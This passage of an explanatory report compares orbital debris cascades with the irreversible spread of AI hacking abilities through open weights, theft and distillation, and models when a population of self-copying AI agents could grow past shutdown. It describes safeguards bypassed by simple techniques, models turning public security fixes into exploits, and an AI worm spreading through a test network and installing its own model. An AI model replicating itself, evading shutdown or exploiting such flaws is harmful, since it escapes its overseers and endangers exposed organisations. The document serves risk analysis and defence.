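The 3% row has no equilibrium, yet after 850 years it has only one piece of debris for every ten working satellites, compared with one for every seven in the stable case in the top row. Unless the solver missed an equilibrium, a region can be past its limit for centuries and still have less debris per working satellite than a stable region.

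Pasiecznik and colleagues concluded that launch activity at the time was sustainable between 200 and 900 km, whereas Lewis and Kessler put everything from 620 km upwards above the runaway threshold. These results need not contradict each other, because the two models make different assumptions. In MOCAT-3, working satellites avoid 80% of collisions with debris and dead satellites, and 99% of those with one another. Dead satellites also sink in MOCAT-3, whereas Lewis and Kessler's simple formula keeps the number of intact objects constant. MOCAT-3 has no separate category for rocket stages, and it assumes that as much sinks into the top shell as sinks out of it.

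The conclusion is also dated. According to ESA, operators put more than 4,000 satellites and other payloads into orbit in 2025, about twice the starting rate in the table, though the comparison is rough because ESA's count covers all orbits. Pasiecznik and colleagues also modelled the plans that operators had filed with the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates satellite frequencies. They found an equilibrium if operators took 21 years to launch all the planned satellites, but none if they took seven.

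MOCAT-3 also casts some doubt on the claim by Kessler and colleagues that one breakup cannot trigger an instability. Unlike the simple formula, the model includes debris hitting other debris and disabling working satellites, which can then no longer dodge. In the model, a shell in stable equilibrium returns to it after a small addition of debris but not after a large enough one.

### What the catalogue of fragments shows

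A cascade would eventually increase the number of tracked fragments. Pardini and Anselmo (2021), in *Evaluating the impact of space activities in low earth orbit*, compared 14 catalogues from 1994 to 2020 in altitude bands 50 km deep. They found no sign of exponential growth in fragments at any altitude. Between 600 and 950 km, where model forecasts are most pessimistic, the total number of objects rose roughly linearly, with bumps after large breakups.

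This is weak evidence against a cascade, because slow exponential growth is almost impossible to tell from linear growth. In Kessler and Anz-Meador's runaway example, the number of fragments took about a century to double. At that pace it would grow by about 20% in 26 years and stay within about 0.4% of a straight line, a difference small enough for a single breakup to hide.

The number of catalogued objects in low Earth orbit has also changed very unevenly. It rose by about 240 a year from 1960 to 1990 and was flat from 1997 to 2007. Three breakups between 2007 and 2009 then raised it by more than 70%. It fell by nearly 170 a year until 2015, when a battery exploded on the old weather satellite NOAA-16, and afterwards rose by 265 a year. Someone looking at the numbers in 2006 might have thought the problem was under control, and in 2009 that a cascade had started, even though the largest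 of the three breakups was a weapons test.

Part of this bumpiness comes from the solar cycle. Fragments fall faster near its peak, when the upper atmosphere is denser, and stay up longer near its minimum. The decline from 2009 to 2015 included the solar maximum of 2014, and the growth that followed coincided with falling solar activity as well as a surge in launches of small satellites. ESA (2025) also attributes the waves in its projected collision counts to uncertainty from the solar cycle.

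Analysts can try to remove the effect of the solar cycle by comparing years at the same point in it, but this leaves one comparison every eleven years, and some cycles are much weaker than others. Pardini and Anselmo think that a long spell of weak solar activity, together with two catastrophic collisions, cancelled out the benefit of two decades of debris rules. Weak solar activity can therefore look like the start of a cascade, and strong activity can hide a real cascade for several years.

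Better radar also makes a cascade harder to identify, because some newly detected fragments have been in orbit for decades. ESA reports a growing number of objects that nobody can link to a particular breakup. Measuring the reproduction number directly would require those links, to show which collision produced the fragment that caused the next one.

### Close approaches, manoeuvres and the CRASH Clock

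Near misses are far more common than collisions, so statistics on them accumulate much faster. In *An Orbital House of Cards*, Sarah Thiele and colleagues estimated that if satellites did not manoeuvre, two catalogued objects somewhere in low Earth orbit would have passed within 1 km of each other every 36 seconds in June 2025, compared with every 3.9 minutes in January 2018. These estimates assume random orbits, but a simulation with the real orbits gave similar intervals of 44 seconds and 3.5 minutes.

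The target area shrinks with the square of the distance, so approaches within 100 m should be a hundred times rarer than approaches within 1 km, or one an hour. The simulation gave one every 42 minutes. Approaches within 10 m should be a hundred times rarer again, or about one every four days, and at that distance large satellites can hit each other.

The CRASH Clock is a more careful version of this extrapolation. For each altitude, it multiplies the densities of two types of object by their relative speed and a collision area, then adds the results for all pairs of types. The standard version counts an approach within 10 m between two satellites or rocket stages as a possible collision, or within 5 m if one object is a fragment. The clock gives the average wait for such an event, so its value of 2.5 days for May 2026 corresponds to a 33% chance of one within 24 hours.

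The CRASH Clock's value is sensitive to these choices. Gizmodo's *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision* reported an early estimate of 2.8 days for June 2025, which Thiele and colleagues later revised to 5.5 days. Using distances of 4.8 m and 2.4 m instead of 10 m and 5 m raises the June 2025 value from 5.5 to 23 days and the January 2018 value from 164 to 701 days. With either set of distances, the clock became about 30 times shorter between those dates. Most of the fall came early in the deployment of large constellations. The Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page lists 102 days for the start of 2020, 26 for 2022 and 6.8 for 2024.

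The number of avoidance manoeuvres depends on both the amount of traffic in orbit and the operator's caution. Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, reported that Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 such manoeuvres in a year. SpaceX has lowered the level of risk at which its satellites move, which raises the count even if orbit is no more crowded.

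None of these measures can show that a cascade has begun. The CRASH Clock estimates how soon the first collision might come if operators lost control, but a cascade depends on how many heavy fragments that collision makes and how long they stay in orbit. The clock's formula includes neither breakups nor drag. A dense fleet at 350 km could have a very short clock, although drag would clear most of its fragments quickly. Conversely, Kessler and Anz-Meador put the region from 800 to 970 km above the runaway threshold in 1999, yet nearly two decades later the clock was still at 164 days. Thiele and colleagues themselves warn against reading the clock as a sign of a runaway.

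### Has it already begun?

Darren McKnight of LeoLabs, a company that tracks satellites by radar, is among the specialists who say that certain altitudes have passed the threshold. Others reply that no cascade is imminent, or that modellers would see one coming. Much of this disagreement disappears once each side says what would count as a cascade:

| Meaning of "the cascade has begun" | Does it hold? |
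|---|---|
| Some altitudes are above the runaway threshold | Yes, from 620 to 1,000 km in Lewis and Kessler's model, which ignores manoeuvres |
| Debris would grow even without launches | Yes, in ESA's simulations |
| Collisions are the main source of new fragments | No, explosions and other breakups still are |
| Tracked fragments are growing exponentially | Not visibly, up to 2020 |
| Satellites can no longer operate in some orbits | No |

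ESA uses "Kessler syndrome" for any growth of debris through collisions, and treats it as already under way. ScienceAlert's *ESA Report Says There's Too Much Junk in Earth Orbit Trunk*, which covered one of ESA's annual reports, said a runaway cascade was coming but added, "We're not there yet". These statements are compatible because ESA means the second row and ScienceAlert seems to mean something closer to the fourth.

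The timescales also differ. *An Orbital House of Cards* describes the first phase of a cascade as slow growth over decades to centuries. Forethought looks about two decades ahead and defines Kessler syndrome as an exponential increase in debris, so it treats the syndrome as a future risk. It considers the syndrome more likely than not within ten years of an enormous expansion of industry if avoidance, clean-up and compliance with the rules do not improve, and less likely than not if they do.

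Some of the dispute is real, though. The simple formula and MOCAT-3 give different answers for the same altitudes, largely because they use different assumptions about how well satellites avoid collisions and what happens to dead ones. Better data on failures and manoeuvres could narrow that gap within a few years, so researchers would not have to wait for collisions.

Modellers arguably did see a cascade coming. Kessler made his calculation for altitudes above 900 km in 1991, 18 years before the first accidental collision between two intact satellites, Iridium-33 and Cosmos-2251. There have still been too few collisions to confirm his result by counting them.

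## When does the spread of an AI capability become irreversible?

The spread of an AI capability sometimes becomes irreversible on an exact date, the day a company releases a model's weights for download. Nobody can date the equivalent point for orbital debris, because modellers have to infer it from simulations. An AI capability can also spread in other ways, and each becomes irreversible at its own point.

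The best-measured example is the ability to break into computers. A model with this ability can find a flaw in software and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in. Attackers want this ability, and so do defenders, who use it to find and repair flaws before attackers use them.

### Five routes

| Route | What could still reverse it | When that stops being possible |
|---|---|---|
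| Publication of weights | Cancelling or postponing the release | When the first outsider has downloaded the file |
| Theft of weights | Seizing every copy the thief made | When one copy is somewhere investigators cannot look |
| Imitation | Closing the imitator's accounts | When the imitator has collected enough of the model's answers |
| Independent rediscovery | An agreement among all capable developers to hold back | When one of them refuses |
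| Falling cost | Controls on chips and computing clusters | When ordinary hardware is enough |

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access over the internet, so it can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options.

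Stealing a model's weights yields the same file that an open release would have made public. An intelligence service that steals weights may have good reason to keep them to itself, so the model gains one new owner instead of thousands. Still, the developer could never verify that it had recovered every copy, because it can't tell a deleted copy from a hidden one. The detection lag could also be long, because copying the file leaves the original in place.

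Imitation, usually called distillation, means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. How well it works is disputed. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models distilled without permission look comparable on selected tests but lack the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had recently stopped being reliably true, citing the cyber abilities of GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry later suggested that its successor, GLM-5.2, might be a distillation of two American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). This is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Limiting who can use a model makes imitation harder, because outsiders have few answers to collect.

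Deleting a model does not stop other developers from building the same capability. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual cyber abilities, and gave access only to selected organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared the same month and did about as well on AISI's cyber tests, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*. If Anthropic had deleted every copy of Mythos Preview at the end of April, a similar capability would still have existed in GPT-5.5.

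Falling cost makes all the other routes easier. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner (2025), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets, two things that governments might try to control. A frontier target is the best model at any moment. Training it takes a huge and growing amount of computing power, so a government can watch the few companies able to do it. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. It may be just as expensive to reach at first, but the cost then falls quickly. Toner compares this to a nuclear weapon that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces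 of uranium.

### Publishing weights is like a breakup with no drag

In the debris model, the runaway threshold is proportional to air density. With no air, the threshold would be zero and any collision would leave permanent debris.

Published weights are close to this limit because people copy them and nothing removes the copies at a significant rate. Z.ai's model page *GLM-5.3*, for the company's next model, recorded 410,074 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions. Many of the downloads were probably repeats by the same users. But even if there were only 100,000 separate copies and 99.9% of their owners agreed to delete them, 100 copies would remain, and any one of them could be used to replace all the deleted ones.

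There is no critical number of copies to calculate, and the release is irreversible from the first download. The number of copies can even stay constant, unless the copies are agents that can start more copies.

Published models become obsolete, which acts like weak drag on orbital debris. A model's file survives, but the flaws the model could find get repaired, and defenders have newer models. Some people therefore argue that only the most capable models matter, because the best model can protect against all weaker ones. Toner thinks this is partly right and works in some cases, but regards it as one part of a defence rather than a reason to restrict access indefinitely.

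A published model can also become more capable after its release, whereas a fragment in orbit never gets heavier. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights it had published in June 2026, and got every improvement from further training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The company wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Anyone with the computing power and the right training method could have attempted the same thing starting from GLM-5.2.

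Z.ai noticed the improvement before publication. On 14 August it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Meanwhile, Z.ai gave selected security partners access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it then published the weights under the MIT licence, which puts almost no conditions on use. Those two weeks were the last time anyone could have reversed the decision to release this model.

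### How long the lag is

If publishing comparable weights is the irreversible step, the most useful number is the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Testers estimate this lag by giving a new open-weight model a set of tasks, finding the closed model with a similar score, and calculating the time between the two release dates.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
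|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | overall capability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | overall capability | 4 months |
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyber | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes these figures in *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its results. The four-month figure for May 2026 is an average since January and corresponds to 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

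The measured lag between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. AISI used 70 short tasks and a few long simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but only one from nearly seven months earlier on the long attacks. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, and because a model may get stuck when it can't sustain a long task, even if it understands the next step. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, also placed GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with a closed model from February 2026, but its overall abilities level with one from December 2025. In Epoch AI's figures, by contrast, open models lag further in cyber than overall.

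Developers may also train their models, deliberately or not, towards tests that anyone can download. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4–6 months on the public ones and 8–10 months on the private ones. Four months therefore probably underestimates the lag on tasks that nobody has prepared for. Defenders should perhaps still plan around the shorter lag, since an attacker needs only the tasks on which the open model has caught up.

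The cost of a fixed ability can fall severalfold within months, but the available comparisons don't show a steady yearly rate. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which leaves out tasks hard enough to make a model fail sometimes. A task cost $15.17 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, released four months later. This is a fall by a factor of 2.5, which would become a factor of about 15 over a year if the same rate continued. In the other pair, a task cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, a fall by a factor of 45. In January 2025, Epoch AI had found that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. These are advertised prices, which include any profit the seller hopes to make.

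Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. GLM-5.3 is far too big for such a card. Its 753 billion parameters take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each, and a high-end gaming card holds around 32, so most people who want to use it have to rent computers. If the one-year lag held for cyber abilities, a model that fits on a gaming card would match Mythos Preview by about April 2027, but the lag comes from general benchmarks and a period before the jump that Mythos Preview made.

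### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released it only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, to give them a head start before comparable models reached everyone else. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026).

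AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish, taking over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. AppSec Adventures (2026), a security blog, gives its average progress as 22 steps. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version finished 6 of 10 attempts in May.

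Open-weight models have since taken the same test:

| Model | Access | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | closed | 16 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | restricted | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | open-weight | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | open-weight | 17 |
| Strongest American models by July | closed | 28.5 |

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished the attack once in ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos Preview's original result was three successes, but if the two models were equally good and had four successes between them, Kimi K3 would get one or none about 29% of the time by chance. The average step reached is better evidence, and on that measure Kimi K3 is only slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. It also failed to gain full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41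 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. The network in "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing the attack only shows that a model can attack a small and poorly defended company.

GLM-5.3 came closer. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's newer model Fable 5. But all eight models in Z.ai's comparison, including GLM-5.2, scored between 77% and 85%, which is too narrow a range to tell whether one model has caught up with another. Scores are much more spread out on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well behind Fable 5's 78%.

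On 29 September Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, and that simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Abdullahi (2026) used the more cautious verb "nears" in the title *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Anthropic sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in Fasano and colleagues' conclusion. But in its own assessment of 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

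Epoch AI's result is less dramatic. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. If the lag is counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, that frontier dates to January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. If it is counted from October, when Epoch AI published the figure, the frontier dates to March or April. The earlier dates are more likely because lags are normally measured from release to release.

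Full parity could plausibly take longer, because Mythos Preview was ahead of the earlier trend. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. A summary on jc-aiwiki puts Mythos Preview's lead over that trend at about seven months, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13. If open-weight models can reproduce the jump at AISI's usual lag of four to seven months, they should match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. If they keep following the old trend instead, they will need about seven months more, until March to June 2027. AISI warned in July that its lag figures do not predict how soon open models will repeat the jump.

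On the same tests, open-weight models had come close to Mythos Preview by the autumn of 2026 but had not clearly matched it. Reversibility, however, depends on whether an attacker can download a model that builds working exploits by itself, not on whether that model equals Mythos Preview. Attackers have been able to do this since the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Critics of open release and at least one prominent defender of it agree on this, but they disagree about how much damage will follow.

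### Adaptation buffers

Toner proposes accepting that dangerous capabilities will spread and using the time before they do. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They urged governments to also reduce the harm that a given level of spread would cause.

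Suppose that open-weight models gain a capability L months after it first appears, and that a defence takes D months to build, starting on the day the capability first appears. If D is longer than L, society is exposed for D − L months. Otherwise, there is no exposure. For example, if L is 6 and D is 10, attackers can use the open-weight model for 4 months before the defence is ready.

| Time to build the defence | L = 4 months | L = 7 months | L = 10 months |
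|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 months | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 24 months | 20 | 17 | 14 |

Delaying publication helps most when a defence takes a moderate time to prepare, because a quick defence would be ready anyway and a slow one would still leave most of the exposure. If L is 4 months, keeping the weights private for another 3 months removes over half of the exposure when the defence takes 9 months, but only 15% when it takes 24.

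A good forecast lets defenders start preparing before a capability appears. Starting three months early gives them as much extra time as delaying the capability's spread by three months. Toner therefore recommends both modest delays in spreading a capability and better forecasts. Defenders who have no access to a restricted model, however, may start months late.

Organisations rarely all install a defence on the same day. If their installation times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of six months from the start, the share still unprotected after L months is e^(−L/6). That share would be 26% at a lag of 8 months, the middle of AISI's range for 2025, and 40% at 5.5 months, the middle of its range for 2026. Shortening the lag by two and a half months leaves about 50% more organisations open to attack, and the slowest to install, which may include hospitals and small utilities, stay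 unprotected for much longer.

Repairs create another problem, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), Epoch AI's researchers report that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 of computing each. It succeeded against six releases. The adaptation buffer doesn't help with such flaws, because the capable model is already available. The only protection is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. The 10,000 vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing give defenders a head start only to the extent that the fixes have reached users.

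Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail. Progress may be so fast that several threats arrive at once, or security practices in critical infrastructure may prove very hard to change. Somebody may also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. GLM-5.3's rapid improvement from an already published base model comes worryingly close to this. She also limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

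### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Open weights have benefits beyond cyber security, and AISI lists several even though it considers the risks irreversible. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending data to anyone, and can adapt it to its own work. It can also rely on the model for years because no provider can change or withdraw it, although this permanence also makes misuse irreversible. Some safety research also needs access to the weights.

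Defenders can use the same open-weight model as attackers, and it may be the only strong model some defenders can get or afford. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In the same article, Papadatos, who thinks the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated. He argues that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

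Preventing the spread altogether would also require great effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points to the inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontations that nuclear nonproliferation has required. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium. Once a file is public, copying it requires no comparable material. Toner reaches a similar conclusion but criticises opponents of control who stop there, because showing that control would fail does not make attacks less harmful.

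The disagreement can be partly tested. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and that, after more than a month, there was little public evidence of change. He expected more incidents but no sudden jump in risk. He also pointed out that his opponents were making a falsifiable prediction, that current open-weight models would cause harm on a new scale by crippling essential computer systems.

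A series of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, which people in the industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" understated the turbulence for anyone who had not expected it. He wrote that little separates technology companies having to work extra hard from public infrastructure going down. But he also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one of several steps towards doing harm. The Firefox attack, for example, only works if the victim visits a website the attacker has prepared.

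People on both sides of the debate expected October's disclosures, so the disclosures cannot settle whether open models mainly help attackers or defenders. Discovered vulnerabilities would rise if attackers were winning, but also if defenders were finding and repairing flaws faster than ever. Better evidence would be the number of attacks that succeed before the victim could have installed a fix, and the damage they do. If open models mainly help defenders, that number should fall after a few unsettled months, including among small organisations. If they mainly help attackers, it should keep rising, fastest among organisations that are slow to update.

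Project Glasswing also allows a comparison between the software its partners examined before August 2026 and the software they didn't. If the head start was valuable, attackers should since have done more damage through the unexamined software, after allowing for how widely people use each product. If neither group suffers unusual damage within a year or so, Lambert is probably right about models at this level. It would also help to know which model the attackers used, but investigators often won't be able to tell, because people who run a model on their own computers leave no records with a provider.

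An answer for GLM-5.3 would not automatically apply to the next model, which may do things GLM-5.3 cannot. The evidence about an open-weight model also arrives after its release, when the release can no longer be undone. A developer that waits can still publish later, but defenders go without the model in the meantime. That favours short delays like Z.ai's, with defenders getting access first, though two weeks is very short when defences take months. Governments have so far concentrated on the releases that are easier to reverse. In June 2026 the American administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported, while anyone could already download GLM-5.2.

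## Could a population of AI agents grow by itself?

Nobody can withdraw a published model, but its copies do nothing until somebody runs them. Agents that could obtain computers and start more agents on them might not need a person to run them.

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) used mathematics from ecology to derive the condition under which a population of AI agents would grow. They call the result a toy theory, meant to make the assumptions explicit, and do not claim to know whether any current population is near a threshold.

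### Units, additions and losses

Crawley and Tanaka call each member of the population a unit, meaning an active AI system with its own model, tools, memory and computing budget. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one unit if they act as one system.

An addition happens when another system becomes active and can help add more. The system may be a new copy, a different model running on computers the agents have acquired, or an agent that somebody else was already running. Copying a file of weights or breaking into a computer isn't an addition by itself, because neither necessarily produces a working agent. A loss happens when an agent runs out of budget, loses access to its computer, or gets caught and shut down.

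| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | number of agents in the population |
| τ | average length of one attempt to add agents |
| q | chance that one agent's own attempt succeeds |
| p(N) | chance that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds |
| κ | agents added per existing agent after a success |
| μ | fraction of agents lost during one attempt |

### Agents that work alone

Suppose that each agent makes its own attempt during each interval τ. On average, the population gains κqN agents and loses μN, so it changes at the rate

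τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. If each success adds one agent and a fifth of the population disappears in each interval, the success rate must be above 20% for the population to grow. At 19%, the population would shrink whether it had ten agents or a million.

An agent lasts 1/μ intervals on average and adds κq agents per interval, so its reproduction number is R = κq/μ. R does not depend on population size, so a laboratory could test agents one at a time and the result would hold for any number of them.

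### Agents that work together

Now suppose that all N agents work on one joint attempt, and that a success lets each of them add κ agents. The equation becomes

τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

This looks almost the same, but the success rate can now rise with N. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions, in which each action opens up several more. If B is the average number of branches, searching one level deeper takes about B times as much work. They assume that each extra level also solves a fixed share of the cases that would otherwise fail, so the chance of failure falls exponentially with the depth d:

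1 − p = (1 − p₀)e^(−ρ(d − d₀))

Here p₀ is the success rate at a depth d₀ that somebody has tested, and ρ measures how much each level helps. If useful work is proportional to the number of agents, N agents can search ln(N/N₀)/ln B levels deeper than a tested group of N₀. Substituting this gives

1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β), where β = ρ/ln B

Crawley and Tanaka call β the collaboration gain. The population breaks even when p(N) equals μ/κ, which happens at the critical size

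N(critical) = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

A population below the critical size shrinks and one above it grows, even though the individual agents are equally capable in both. If μ is at least as large as κ, there is no critical size, because losses would match or exceed additions even if every attempt succeeded.

Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. In 1932 Allee and Bowen found that goldfish exposed to colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. In a weak Allee effect, each member does better in a larger population, but even a small population can grow. In a strong Allee effect, a population dies out if it starts below a certain size and grows if it starts above it. Researchers have studied such thresholds as a way of containing gene-edited species, since a few escaped animals would be too small a population to survive.

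Similarly, R in the debris model rises with the number of intact objects and reaches 1 at the runaway threshold.

### A critical size of 463

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents. The group of 16 succeeds in 10% of its attempts, but the population needs 20% to replace its losses. The collaboration gain is 0.035, so doubling the group lowers the chance of failure only from 90% to 87.8%. The critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents.

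| Agents | Success rate | R |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 15.6% | 0.78 |
| 463 | 20% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 1.41 |

The laboratory would be correct that 16 agents cannot sustain themselves, but it would be wrong to conclude the same about 500. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, while its published results for groups of agents on security-related tasks cover at most 16 agents. The tasks differ, but the deployed population was more than 600 times the size of the tested one.

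The figure of 463 is very fragile, however, because the collaboration gain appears in the exponent as 1/β. With everything else unchanged, the critical size varies as follows:

| Collaboration gain | Critical size |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 5,800 |
| 0.025 | about 1,800 |
| 0.035 | about 463 |
| 0.05 | about 170 |
| 0.069 | about 90 |

Narrowing this range would take a great deal of testing. A group of 32 agents would succeed 11.2% of the time with a gain of 0.02, and 13.1% of the time with a gain of 0.05. To tell these apart with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, a laboratory would need about 1,900 runs with 32 agents, even if it already knew the 10% figure exactly. It probably wouldn't know it exactly, because an estimate based on ten successes in 100 runs has a standard error of 3 percentage points. An error that large would move the critical size to about 180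 or 1,200, depending on its direction.

The formula also can't hold at every size, because with a gain of 0.05 and a 10% success rate for 16 agents, it gives a single agent a negative chance of success. Crawley and Tanaka use it only above the tested size, so anyone who measures the gain in small groups has to assume the gain is the same in large ones.

Chance also makes the threshold less sharp, because the equation describes averages and a joint attempt succeeds or fails for everyone at once. If a success doubles the population and a fifth of the agents are lost in every interval, the population is multiplied by 1.8 in an interval with a success and by 0.8 in any other. At 463 agents, the average over many such populations stays constant. But a typical population has one success in five intervals, which leaves it at 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or 74%, of its original size, while a few lucky populations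 keep the average up. For the typical population to break even, the success rate has to be about 27.5%, which takes about 7,800 agents. If additions and losses were both a tenth as large, about 620 agents would be enough. A laboratory can't treat these higher break-even sizes as a safety margin, though, because one success would take a population from 300 agents to 540, past the critical size of 463.

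### What the model assumes

The assumption that additions are proportional to the population fits when the agents jointly find a way in that all of them can then use, but not when they find one server with room for a fixed number of agents. If each success in the example added 100 agents regardless of population size, and the population lost 20% per interval, 16 agents would grow to about 73 and level off. Small populations would grow and large ones would shrink, which is the reverse of an Allee effect.

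The model also keeps the loss rate constant. If a larger population is easier to notice, the loss rate will rise as the population grows, and growth may stop. If the loss rate in the example were 50% higher, the agents would need a 30% success rate and the critical size would rise from 463 to about 21,000. The loss rate could instead fall if there were more agents than defenders could handle.

Whether a population of AI agents could grow by itself depends on who can shut the agents down. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may share a set of rules, or the agents may operate on the open internet with no central authority. One organisation can act against the whole population only in the first setting. A population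 of the same agents could therefore shrink inside a company's network but grow outside it.

Unlike real networks, the model has unlimited resources. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from one machine to another, in a sealed network of 33 machines. Over seven days, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines on average, taking about five days to reach half the network. In two of the 15 runs, it reached a seventh generation of copies.

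These conditions were very favourable, since every machine had a planted weakness and none had active defences. With constant rates of addition and loss, the equation for agents working alone predicts exponential growth, but the worm grew roughly linearly at first and then slowed as it ran short of easy targets. In the main runs, the researchers also supplied the processors that ran the model, which the worm would otherwise have needed most. In a separate test, it set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).

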